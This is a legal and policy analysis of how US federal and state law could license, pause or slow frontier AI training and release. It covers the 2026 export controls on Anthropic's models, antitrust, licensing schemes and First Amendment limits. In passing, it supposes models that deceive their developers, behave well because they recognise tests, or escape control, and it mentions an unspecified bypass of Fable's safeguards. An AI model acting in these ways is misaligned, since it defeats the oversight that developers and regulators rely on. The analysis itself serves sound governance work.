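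| Power | Chips | Training in the United States | Release of models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Arguably, by allocating them | Only indirectly, through chips and reporting duties | Very doubtful |
| IEEPA | Foreign buyers and foreign cloud customers | Not a domestic company's own training run | Foreign customers, unless models count as informational materials |
| Export controls | Strong for chips going abroad | Only by keeping foreign staff away from the weights | Unpublished weights sent abroad; remote use is in dispute |

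The government also has some leverage as a customer. LawAI thinks courts would probably uphold an order that put safety conditions into federal AI contracts, but a company could escape them by giving up the contracts. A more drastic option is section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934, which lets the President close or seize certain devices that emit radio waves during a national emergency. The definition of these devices might cover data center computers, but no President has used the section and nobody knows whether a court would accept that reading.

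### The restrictions of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which created a voluntary review for models with advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models to cover, using a threshold based on classified tests. Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in this scheme authorizes mandatory licensing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a voluntary review leaves a gap if a major developer declines to take part.

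Ten days later the government imposed a licence requirement anyway, under export law. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department about its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The two share the same underlying technology, but Fable, which is for the general public, has stricter safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order to cut off all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for all customers within hours. Rozenshtein calls this the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

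The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could produce a working cyber weapon. He said Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the method had uncovered only a few minor vulnerabilities, all previously known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. Outsiders could not judge who was right because, according to Anthropic, the letter gave no details and officials had offered only verbal evidence.

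The letter's legal basis was also doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June. The letter cited a rule about military intelligence in a few countries, including Russia and China, but it applied equally to customers in Norway and Beijing and identified no military use. "Is informed" letters normally concern particular buyers, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

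It is also doubtful that Anthropic was exporting anything. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and the bureau explained in 2016 that potential access is not a release. Someone who sends Fable a question gets an answer and never sees the weights. Commerce could respond that foreign laboratories can *distil* a model by training their own on its answers to huge numbers of questions. The Harvard Law Review essay finds this unconvincing, because the deemed-export rule exempts compiled software even though an engineer can, with great effort, reconstruct the source code from it.

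Rozenshtein was more sympathetic to the government, and thought some dangerous answers might themselves count as controlled technology. But he was writing the day before the letter became public, and the letter restricted the models as a whole. He also mentioned that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access. That bill would have been largely unnecessary if Commerce already had that power.

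The courts had little time to settle any of this. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. On 26 June the government let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to some "trusted" American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls completely, as CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports. *Anthropic Export Controls*, from a less established outlet, The AZB, reports that Anthropic promised to work with officials on security protocols for future models, and that Commerce reserved the right to require licences again if the company broke its commitments.

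OpenAI held back the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and offered the model only to a small group of vetted partners. Altman said that extensive testing was "not a bad idea" but that he disliked "the government picking the customers". The government needs no statute to make such a request, and OpenAI had good reason to agree because it had just seen a competitor lose its best products overnight.

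Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that these actions amounted to a "de facto" licensing scheme. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used similar language when he wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. But the scheme covered the release of finished models. Nothing in the order's known terms stopped Anthropic's American staff from using Mythos 5 for research or from training its successor, the activities a slowdown has to limit.

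### How an executive pause would fare in court

If a President ordered every developer to stop large training runs and one refused, a court would ask what law authorized the order. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court blocked President Truman's seizure of the steel mills during the Korean War because neither Congress nor the Constitution had authorized it. The government would therefore have to find authority for the pause in an existing statute, and recent decisions have made that harder.

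Under the *major questions doctrine*, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to decide a matter of great economic or political significance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court considered an EPA plan to shift electricity generation from coal towards gas, wind and solar power. The Clean Air Act let the EPA choose the "best system of emission reduction", but the Court held that this wording did not clearly authorize the agency to restructure the energy market. Mark and Scher have no doubt that the doctrine would apply to AI licensing, since private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024. It would surely also apply to a pause. The Defense Production Act's power to "allocate materials" is no clearer an authorization to stop AI research than the Clean Air Act's wording was to close coal plants.

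Declaring an emergency would not necessarily give the President the power to act. Trump had used IEEPA's power to "regulate ... importation" to impose broad tariffs, but on 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that those words do not authorize tariffs. Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court’s Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026) reports that the vote was 6–3. Chief Justice John Roberts also rejected the argument that emergencies and foreign affairs fall outside the major questions doctrine. He suggested that courts should be sceptical when a President cites an emergency to take over Congress's powers, according to SCOTUSblog's *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs* (2026). Only three justices relied on the doctrine, so that part of the opinion is not binding. The three Democratic appointees reached the same result by reading the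 statute in the ordinary way.

A pause under IEEPA would have one legal advantage over the tariffs, because the act expressly lets the President "prohibit" transactions. The transactions must still involve a foreign interest. A government lawyer could argue that almost every frontier developer meets this requirement because it has foreign shareholders, but that argument would turn a sanctions law into a general power over American industry. The justices who rejected the tariffs would have strong reasons to reject it too, whichever method of interpretation they used.

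Export controls are harder to challenge, even when officials stretch them, because in 2018 Congress exempted export control decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law under which companies normally sue agencies. A challenger would have to prove that Commerce violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded its powers. Without the exemption, a challenger could rely on *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), which rests on that act. In that case, the Supreme Court ended the 40-year-old practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges now interpret the statute themselves and give the agency's view only as much weight as its reasoning and consistency deserve. A claim by Commerce that remote use is an export would deserve little weight, because Commerce said nearly the opposite in 2016.

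These obstacles matter only if someone sues. In June both Anthropic and OpenAI complied, and a developer that favors a slowdown or depends on government contracts might obey an order it could defeat in court. Such a pause would last until one company chose to sue, and the company most eager to race would have the most to gain from doing so.

Congress could remove most of the uncertainty with a clear statute. Mark and Scher think it would not have to list every measure if it clearly gave the agency authority to restrict models. Congress must also give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, since it cannot delegate its power to legislate. Courts apply this test leniently. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a law that lets an agency set charges on telephone companies at a level "sufficient" to fund universal service. A statute requiring officials to lower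 a compute ceiling as methods improved, to prevent named capabilities, would probably meet the test. A general instruction to regulate AI in the public interest might meet it too, but a pause based on that instruction would invite a major questions challenge.

### What a state could do

States do not need a grant of power from Congress, because they have general authority to protect the health and safety of their residents. California could therefore go beyond its disclosure law and require a license for large training runs, or cap their size. It is in the best position to try, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there. But the companies could train in data centers elsewhere, and if the law covered that training too, they could move their researchers out of the state.

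A state that tried to control training outside its borders would face a constitutional objection. In The Regulatory Review's *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy*, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier argues that developers cannot train a separate model for each state, so New York's rules on training would bind the whole country, including people who cannot vote in New York. He traces the ban on such laws to several clauses of the Constitution, but concedes that the Supreme Court has said little about it and that its source remains unsettled.

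The states have a better case than his essay suggests. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law that bans the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all the farms were in other states. The Court refused to treat a law as invalid just because it changes how people do business elsewhere. By the same reasoning, New York could ban the sale of models whose developers had exceeded its limits on training. Developers could still argue that the burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeded the benefit to New York, and their argument would be stronger because they can't train a separate model for each state.

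Even a valid sales ban would be poorly suited to a slowdown. It would not cover a model that the developer never sells and uses only to build the next one, which is how AI research automation works. A developer might also choose to leave one state's market rather than slow down.

### Preemption as a ceiling or a floor

Congress could take these powers away from the states. A federal law can act as a *ceiling*, which stops states from setting stricter rules, or as a *floor*, which displaces weaker state laws but leaves stricter ones in force. Trump has tried to restrain the states without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365 in December 2025. The order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, and it cut off some broadband funding to states with "onerous" ones. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so the task force has to persuade a court that the law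 violates the Constitution or an existing federal statute.

According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), the first draft by Obernolte and Trahan, released in June 2026, would have let states keep regulating how people use AI but barred them for three years from regulating how companies build it. States could not have imposed a slowdown during that time.

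After criticism from both parties, the two sponsors of the FRONTIER Act narrowed its preemption clause to transparency, audits and incident reporting. A state limit on training compute falls outside those subjects, so it might survive. A developer could still argue that the limit obstructs the federal law's purpose, and courts sometimes set aside state laws on that ground even when Congress has not expressly preempted them.

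Trahan's November rewrite turned the clause into a floor, which the industry opposes. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Computer & Communications Industry Association counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law, and estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate depends on the association's own assumptions. It also covers state AI laws in general, so it is weak evidence of what a few rules for the largest developers would cost.

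ARI wants Congress to preempt state law only where it has imposed strong federal rules on the same subject, and to rule out any implied preemption beyond that. For a slowdown, federal law is safer as a floor, which would let California set a tighter limit than Congress did but would not let any state loosen the national one. If federal law were a ceiling, no state could go further than Congress, even if the federal limit were weak.

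### Agreements among the companies

A company can usually slow down by itself without breaking antitrust law, as Anthropic has done, but competitors risk breaking it if they agree to slow down together. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some of them automatically, including most agreements between competitors to fix prices or limit output, and judge others by their overall effect on competition. A promise by rivals not to train larger models for a year looks much like a limit on output, since it delays products that would have competed for customers. Violations can bring criminal fines of up to $100 million for a company and up to 10 years in prison for its executives, and private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses.

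In 1969 the Justice Department brought an antitrust case accusing the big American car makers of conspiring to delay the development of pollution controls, and they settled by agreeing to stop. AI developers would have a more sympathetic reason for delay, but it might not help them. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favor of competition. Companies would be making much the same argument if they defended a joint pause by saying that racing makes AI dangerous. A narrower agreement on how to test models would be easier to defend, since it could help customers compare them.

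Under antitrust law, companies may imitate one another as long as they have not agreed to do so. But a chief executive who announces that he will wait if his competitors wait comes close to making them an offer. Informal approval from the White House would not protect the companies. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies claimed that federal officials had known of and accepted their scheme to raise prices, and the Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity without authority from Congress.

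Section 708 of the Defense Production Act allows companies to make *voluntary agreements* in support of national defense under government supervision, and LawAI suggests that they could use it to pause or pace the growth of training runs. The President must first find that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defense. The companies then work out an agreement in meetings that officials oversee. Before it takes effect, the Attorney General must consult the chair of the Federal Trade Commission and find that a less anticompetitive arrangement would not achieve its purpose. The agreement gives participants a defense against civil and criminal antitrust claims for what they do under it. It lasts up to five years unless the government renews it.

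The Federal Emergency Management Agency used section 708 of the Defense Production Act in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic, and the section does not expire with the rest of the act. But the President must be willing to use it, and companies cannot be forced to join an agreement or stay in one.

A state could offer similar protection. Federal antitrust law does not apply to private conduct that a state has clearly chosen to allow and actively supervises, so California could in principle approve and oversee a joint slowdown. Officials would have to review what the companies did, not just sign the agreement. Congress could also write a specific exemption, or impose the limit itself, in which case the companies would need no agreement. The companies could lobby for such a law together, because the Supreme Court has held since *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr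 Motor Freight* (1961) that competitors may jointly ask the government for a law even if it would restrict competition.

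## Licences for training and deployment

A law can forbid dangerous training runs and punish any company that starts one, or it can make companies get permission first. Punishment comes too late if the harm is irreversible, or if thieves have already copied the weights. A licence requirement lets officials review the plan and refuse it before the run starts. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024), which sets out a detailed scheme for licensing AI, calls this *approval regulation*. Under this approach, a company may not sell a product, or in some cases even develop it, until a regulator accepts experimental evidence that it is safe.

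Much of the later work builds on *Frontier AI Regulation* by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), who came from universities, think tanks, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They gave three reasons for special rules: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model once the public has it, and copies spread quickly. Licensing was one of several options they discussed, and they were more confident about licensing deployment than development. They also warned that a badly designed system could stifle useful work. Altman told the Senate in 2023 that OpenAI supported licensing.

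### One training run from application to release

Suppose the law requires a licence for training runs above 10²⁶ operations, the threshold Salvador takes from Biden's 2023 executive order. A company plans a run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations on 100,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, which would take about 35 days if the chips ran continuously. Under Salvador's scheme, which he bases mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, the company would report its planned compute before starting. Officials could also review a somewhat smaller run if it used a new design, because that design may produce a more capable model with the same compute.

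The company then applies for permission to train. It describes the model, its training data and its intended users, and gives a timetable showing how many operations each stage will take. It also predicts how the model will score at *checkpoints*, which are copies saved partway through training for testing. It sets out its safety measures and names the data centers it will use, which must be secure enough to keep out anyone who might want to steal the model.

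Mark and Scher would require a safety case before development begins. Since the company can't yet test the model, it would have to base its argument on earlier models and on safeguards with some margin for error. A board of officials and independent experts would review the application, examining the predicted scores most closely because the necessary safeguards depend on them. Overestimating the scores would mean paying for protection the company doesn't need, while underestimating them could force it to stop partway through development. If satisfied, the board would issue an authorization that sets the compute, sites and safeguards.

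During training, the company tests each checkpoint and inspectors visit the sites. If the model matches the best existing one on day 12, when the company had predicted day 35, the board could demand stronger security or halt the run. Meanwhile, officials and the company agree on the requirements for the finished model and the tests that will show whether it meets them. Aviation rules state such requirements exactly. For example, a twin-engine airliner must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2% once it is 400 feet above the runway. Nobody has a comparable number for a model's willingness to deceive its developer. Salvador thinks this may be the most troubling problem for his scheme, and suggests that requirements state general principles until regulators know more.

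A company will probably want to use its model internally before it sells access. Salvador would set separate requirements for internal use, which could be lighter on issues such as bias because only trusted employees see the answers. Using a model to automate AI research needs stricter requirements than a public chatbot, since the model may help to build its successor. A slowdown law should therefore require a separate decision on internal use. Officials could let staff use the model for accounting but bar its use in AI research for nine months. They would need inspectors to enforce this, because no customer would notice a violation.

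To release a model, the company runs the agreed tests and officials verify the results. If the model passes, the regulator issues a licence stating who may use it, under what conditions, and what monitoring the company must continue. Mark and Scher recommend licences that expire unless renewed, because a permanent licence might give the company a permanent legal entitlement.

To revoke a licence early, the government would usually have to hold a hearing first. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Supreme Court held that Georgia could not suspend an uninsured driver's licence after an accident without first considering whether he might be at fault. Courts let the government act before a hearing when the danger is urgent, as with spoiled food. Revocation would not stop people from running a model whose weights they had already downloaded. By contrast, when the FAA grounded the Boeing 737-9 MAX in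 2024, the aircraft stayed on the ground until inspectors had checked them.

### When the default is refusal

In ordinary licensing, a company that meets the published requirements gets its licence, and officials may give it the benefit of the doubt. In a slowdown, they would refuse a licence unless the company showed that its model was safe. The difference matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose tests find no sign that a model would sabotage research, but the assessors cannot rule out that it behaved well because it recognised the tests. A regulator that might ordinarily approve the model and monitor it would refuse the licence during a slowdown.

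American drug law has already made a similar change. In 1937 a liquid medicine made with a chemical used in antifreeze killed more than 100 people, and Congress responded the next year by requiring companies to submit evidence of safety before they sold a new drug. A company could go ahead if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not object within 60 days. Since 1962, companies have had to wait for the FDA to approve the drug. An AI statute also has to say what happens if officials miss their deadline. If a missed deadline meant approval, a company could get a licence by submitting more documents than a small office could review in time.

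Even a strict safety standard does not delay a company that already meets it. A legislature that wanted a slower pace would have to add another condition, such as a compute ration or a yearly limit on the number of licences. Anderljung and colleagues mention a milder option, a standard against large jumps in capability from one generation to the next. Officials could then tell the company in the example to train a smaller model first.

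### What aircraft, drugs and reactors contribute

Aviation regulation offers a way to handle new designs. The FAA starts from a standard code and adds *special conditions* for features the code did not anticipate. The Airbus A380 needed 32 of them. Frontier models would also need many, because each generation can do things the previous one could not.

Salvador points out that American commercial aviation had only two deaths from 2010 to the time he wrote, with more than ten million flights a year. A collision near Washington has since killed 67 people, in January 2025, but the record is still very good. It took decades of crash investigations to achieve, and it also depends on who does the checking. The FAA lets manufacturers' employees do much of the certification work. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, a congressional investigation found that the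 agency had left too much to Boeing. An AI regulator with too few engineers would be tempted to leave too much to AI developers.

The idea of testing in stages comes from drug regulation. A company tries a drug on a few people, then on larger groups, and the FDA can intervene before each stage. A developer could likewise release a model to a hundred users before releasing it to a million. One stage of a drug trial can take up to four years, whereas training a frontier model takes months, so Salvador proposes that officials plan the final tests during training. Small trials are good for finding common side effects, but they are much less useful for learning how a model would behave if it had a real chance to escape control, because a careful trial never gives it that chance.

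Nuclear licensing separates permission to build from permission to operate, and it requires safety features in the design itself. Mark and Scher think the equivalent features for AI would include cutting a system off from outside networks and preventing it from copying its weights elsewhere. When the two decisions are separate, a company can spend heavily on something it may never use. The Shoreham reactor on Long Island cost about $6 billion and never operated commercially, largely because state and county officials refused to take part in an evacuation plan. A developer in the same position would lobby hard for approval, and in the meantime it would have to protect the model's weights from theft. Regulators therefore have good reason to make most of their refusals before training starts.

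### ControlAI's licences and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill

ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, proposes three kinds of licence in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*. One is a training licence, required for runs above 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of Salvador's threshold. Another is a compute licence, required for data centers and cloud companies that can perform more than 10¹⁷ operations a second, which takes only 100 of the chips in the example above. A data center at that speed would need more than three years to perform 10²⁵ operations, so the low threshold would help officials catch a company that split a large run among many small sites. It would also require licences from many operators who pose no danger.

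The third licence, an application licence, would cover anyone who builds a product on a licensed model. It would stop a developer from getting a general-purpose model approved for one harmless use and then selling it for any use. Approval would be automatic for products that closely resembled existing ones, but thousands of software companies would still have to apply. The licence would add little to a slowdown because those companies are not building the next frontier model. ControlAI would also prohibit some capabilities at any level of compute, including the ability of AI systems to improve other AI systems.

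The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill before Congress, would require only testing. Its sponsors, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, had called for licences in 2023, two years before they introduced the bill in September 2025. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to join a testing program at the Energy Department and hand over code, training data and weights on request. Anyone who deployed such a model without taking part would be fined at least $1 million a day.

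The bill sets no pass mark, so a developer that cooperated fully could release a model that failed every test. It defines deployment as giving access to people outside the company, so it does not restrict internal research use. Its main value for a slowdown would be the evidence it produced. Within 360 days, the department would have to recommend a permanent system to Congress, including any licensing requirements. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* showed no action on the bill between its referral to committee and June 2026. The bill will lapse in January unless Congress passes it.

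| | Salvador | ControlAI | Hawley–Blumenthal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations for training; 10¹⁷ a second for data centers | 10²⁶ operations |
| Permission to train | Yes | Yes | No |
| Permission to release | Yes | Yes, for each application | Only proof of taking part in tests |
| Internal use | Its own category of requirements | Ban on AI systems that improve others | Not counted as deployment |
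| Agency | Undecided; Energy serves as his example | Preferably an independent commission | Energy Department |

### Which agency, and how fast it could write rules

The Commerce Department already has staff who test frontier models at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the US AI Safety Institute. The Energy Department runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, so it has scientists, supercomputers and long experience of keeping secrets. ControlAI advises against the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, because legal limits on their dealings with Americans would make it hard to work with American companies.

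Commerce and Energy also both have a mission to promote American technology, which could make them reluctant to hold it back. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split the two jobs in 1974. ControlAI proposes an independent commission with members from both parties serving staggered terms. Its independence would be less secure than it appears, because the Supreme Court has been narrowing Congress's power to protect agency heads from dismissal by the President since *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020).

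The agency would need machine learning engineers and security specialists whom the companies also want to hire. ControlAI proposes paying for them through fees on the industry, as the FDA does. If the fees were charged per application, a strict regulator would lose income every time a company decided not to apply, so a yearly charge on the largest developers would suit a slowdown better.

Writing the rules could take longer than training the models. Under *notice-and-comment* procedure, an agency publishes a draft rule, invites public comments, and must answer them before it issues the final version. According to Mark and Scher, the White House budget office can take 90 days to review the draft, comments usually take another 30 to 60 days, and the budget office can then spend 90 days on the final version. These steps can take up to 240 days, not counting the time the agency spends drafting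 the rule and answering comments. On the estimates of algorithmic progress given earlier, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of about 2 to 15 in that time. A new form that collects the same information from ten or more companies can take a further 208 days to prepare and publicise, and the budget office can take 60 more to review it.

An agency can skip public comment on a rule for *good cause*, which courts interpret narrowly, or if the rule concerns military or foreign affairs. In *Jifry v. FAA* (2004), a federal appeals court let aviation officials use the good-cause exception for security rules on pilots' certificates, more than a year after the September 2001 attacks that prompted them. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt an AI regulator from most of these procedures. But comments also catch mistakes. Salvador mentions that public comments exposed several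 loopholes in the 2022 controls on chip exports, which officials cited when they tightened the controls a year later.

A licensing agency might do better to put the numbers that change fastest in individual licences rather than in a general rule. Federal law treats granting a licence as a decision about one case, so the agency could lower a company's compute limit in its next licence without rewriting the rule. It would still have to explain its decision and treat similar companies alike, or a court could overturn it as arbitrary.

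Slow rulemaking also does less damage when the default is refusal, since a company waiting for new rules isn't training. The exception is the threshold that determines who needs a licence, because dangerous runs can go ahead without review if it falls out of date. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill is weakest on this point, because the Energy Secretary could replace its 10²⁶ threshold only if Congress enacted a resolution approving the change.

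### Whether code and weights are speech

Under the First Amendment, American courts are especially hostile to a *prior restraint*, a government act that forbids speech before it occurs. If training or releasing a model counts as speech, a licence requirement looks like a prior restraint. The Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech, so both sides in a legal challenge would start with encryption cases from the 1990s.

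Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it. The government treated encryption software as a weapon and told him he needed an export licence. He sued. In 1996 a federal district court in California agreed that *source code*, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech. Barnes Richardson's *Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals Finds That the Export Administration Regulations* (2003) reports that on 6 May 1999 a panel of the appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold a later ruling that the export rules were an invalid prior restraint.

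The panel's decision in *Bernstein* no longer has any force, although people often cite it as if it settled the matter. The government asked for a rehearing before a larger group of judges, and on 30 September 1999 the Ninth Circuit (1999) granted the request and withdrew the panel's opinion. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the government then loosened its rules before the rehearing, and in April 2000 the court sent the case back to the district court. According to Bernstein's own website, cr.yp.to, the government backed away from its remaining rules at a hearing in October 2002, and the judge then dismissed the case because no concrete dispute remained. The court withdrew its own opinion, contrary to Mark and Scher's statement that the government withdrew the case. The panel's ruling therefore doesn't bind even the courts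 of California, where most frontier developers are based.

*Junger v. Daley* (2000) is a firmer precedent. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for his students. The Sixth Circuit, whose rulings bind federal courts in Ohio and three other states, held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But it added that judges should consider what the code can do when weighing the government's reasons for regulating it. This helps regulators, because the case for licensing frontier models rests on what the models can do.

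Applying these cases to AI, Mark and Scher expect courts to protect training algorithms, which engineers write, read and discuss, but not weights, which are numbers that people don't use to express ideas to each other. They compare weights to *object code*, the version of a program meant for machines. In their reading, the Bernstein panel left object code unprotected, but the court withdrew that opinion, so the comparison has to be justified without relying on it.

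The argument that model weights aren't speech because nobody can read them is open to challenge, since nobody can read the grooves of a record either, yet the First Amendment protects the music. A government lawyer could reply that a musician chooses what goes on a record, while a developer doesn't choose what its model will later tell users. Mark and Scher think courts will probably protect the model's answers, both as the speech of the people who use the model and because listeners have a right to receive information. A rule that took a public model away from its users would therefore raise a harder First Amendment question than a rule against training a new one.

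A licence to train has the best chance of avoiding the First Amendment altogether, because it regulates the use of a large industrial machine, but it might still be challenged as a restriction on speech. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers use, although paper and ink are not speech. Developers would argue that chips, like paper and ink, are used to produce speech.

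### Whether licensing could survive as a prior restraint

Mark and Scher expect licensing to survive even if courts decide that AI models are speech. They distinguish an outright ban on publication, which courts almost never allow, from an *administrative prior restraint*, in which officials apply known standards and the applicant can appeal. A ban on publishing research is closer to an outright ban. In *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which supervised their work, describes it as a starting point for further analysis.

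Much would depend on whether a court considered the rules *content-neutral*. A rule is content-neutral if it applies whatever the speaker says, like a limit on the volume of concerts in a park. The government must show that such a rule serves an important interest and isn't much broader than necessary. Courts have upheld several software laws on this basis. If a rule depends on content, the government must show that it is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest, which is much harder. A test of whether a model gives instructions for making a bioweapon depends on what the model says, so a court might well apply the stricter standard.

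Mark and Scher think a licensing law could pass even the stricter test. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government forbid Americans to train designated terrorist groups in peaceful conflict resolution, without proof that the groups planned an imminent attack on the United States. The government has a similar interest in preventing AI-assisted bioweapons. Mark and Scher are less sure that judges would accept the risk of losing control over AI as a justification, since some may find it too speculative.

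A limit on pace may be easier to defend than a safety test. A compute ceiling applies equally to a model that writes poems and one that designs viruses, and officials can enforce it without reading what either produces. But the limits that fit the risk best, such as a ceiling on dangerous capabilities, are the most likely to look like judgements about content.

If a court did treat the licence as a restraint on speech, the law would need the safeguards that the Supreme Court set out in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Ronald Freedman, who ran a cinema in Baltimore, showed a film without first submitting it to the state's censors. The Court overturned his conviction because the censors could delay a film for a long time and left its owner to fight them in court. From *Freedman* and later cases, Mark and Scher derive four requirements:

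- The law must give officials clear standards for granting or refusing a licence.
- Officials must decide promptly.
- The applicant must be able to take a refusal to court.
- The government must carry the burden of justifying the refusal.

The last requirement, which puts the burden of proof on the government, conflicts with the central idea of a slowdown, that the developer has to show its model is safe. Suppose the regulator refuses a licence because nobody knows how to test for deception. In court, the government might then have to prove that the model is dangerous, using the same inadequate tests. Requiring promptness is also a problem, because the refusal could last for years until the science improves.

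Later cases make licensing somewhat easier to defend. In *FW/PBS v. Dallas* (1990), which concerned licences for sexually oriented businesses, three justices would have relieved the city of the burden of proof, partly because a business with money at stake has a strong incentive to sue. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court held that the *Freedman* procedures do not apply to a content-neutral permit system for events in a park. A carefully drafted statute would therefore limit the pace of development through a content-neutral rule, such as a compute ceiling, rather than by refusing models one at a time. It could still require companies to submit a safety case, as long as officials had to decide by a fixed date, give reasons, and defend a refusal in court with evidence. A standard that no company could meet would be risky, because a judge might treat it as a ban.

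### Incumbents and open models

The most common objection to licensing is that it protects the companies that already have licences, because new companies can't afford a hundred compliance staff as large developers can. OpenAI's early support for licensing made critics more suspicious. Salvador accepts that the process could be too expensive for small companies and that the government might have to subsidise them. The usual reply is that a high threshold exempts small companies, since any company that can afford 10²⁶ operations can also afford the legal costs of a licence.

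That reply is weaker in a slowdown. Officials would have to lower the threshold as methods improved, and each reduction would bring smaller companies under the licence requirement. A freeze on new frontier models would also let the existing developers keep selling the best ones while nobody could train a competitor. The regulator could let newcomers train up to the level of models already on sale, which would preserve some competition without advancing the frontier. But more companies would then have powerful models to guard, and some would guard them badly. Congress would have to choose between more competition and fewer places from which a model could escape.

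The other main objection is that licensing would end the release of powerful *open-weight* models, which anyone can download, study and modify. Independent researchers depend on such models to check what developers claim, and small companies use them to avoid relying on a few suppliers. A licence with continuing conditions hardly makes sense for an open-weight model, because the developer can't monitor its users, withdraw it or stop someone from removing its safeguards. ControlAI's scheme, which would require approval for significant modifications, would be almost impossible to enforce once thousands of people had copies.

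Supporters of licensing answer that this is why officials should decide before release. Mark and Scher compare publishing a dangerous model with the aid in *Holder*, because both give resources to people whom the donor can't control. Rather than ban all open releases, officials could approve one if testers, after trying to strip out the safeguards, found that the model added little to what the public could already download. They could also require a period of restricted access first, so that problems appeared while the developer could still withdraw the model. Open models would then lag further behind the frontier. That would be a loss for researchers who need to examine the most capable systems, but the regulator could reduce it by giving them supervised access to the weights.

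## Limits on research and publication

A cap on compute becomes steadily less effective as methods improve, so a slowdown of more than a few months would probably have to limit research as well as chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would limit both, although it acknowledges that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea".

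The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and leaves clusters of up to 16 Nvidia H100 chips unmonitored. At the start, 16 chips would need about two years to reach that limit. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, the slowest estimate given earlier, the same chips could match the results of that two-year run in about a week after just over four years.

Progress also comes in jumps. In 2017, Google researchers published the *transformer*, the design that nearly all language models now use. By one estimate, it cut the necessary compute about sevenfold, as much as two ordinary years of progress. Officials can lower the compute ceiling on a schedule to account for steady gains, but they can't plan for a jump like that, and an approach to AI that needed few chips would make the ceiling useless.

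### Which research a law would cover

The draft agreement would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or makes the rules harder to enforce. The second kind includes research on *distributed training*, which spreads one training run over many small sites. Barnett points out that frontier companies and smaller groups still publish distributed training methods.

Work on narrow systems such as self-driving cars would remain unrestricted. Companies could still train medium-sized models under supervision, using only methods that inspectors had approved.

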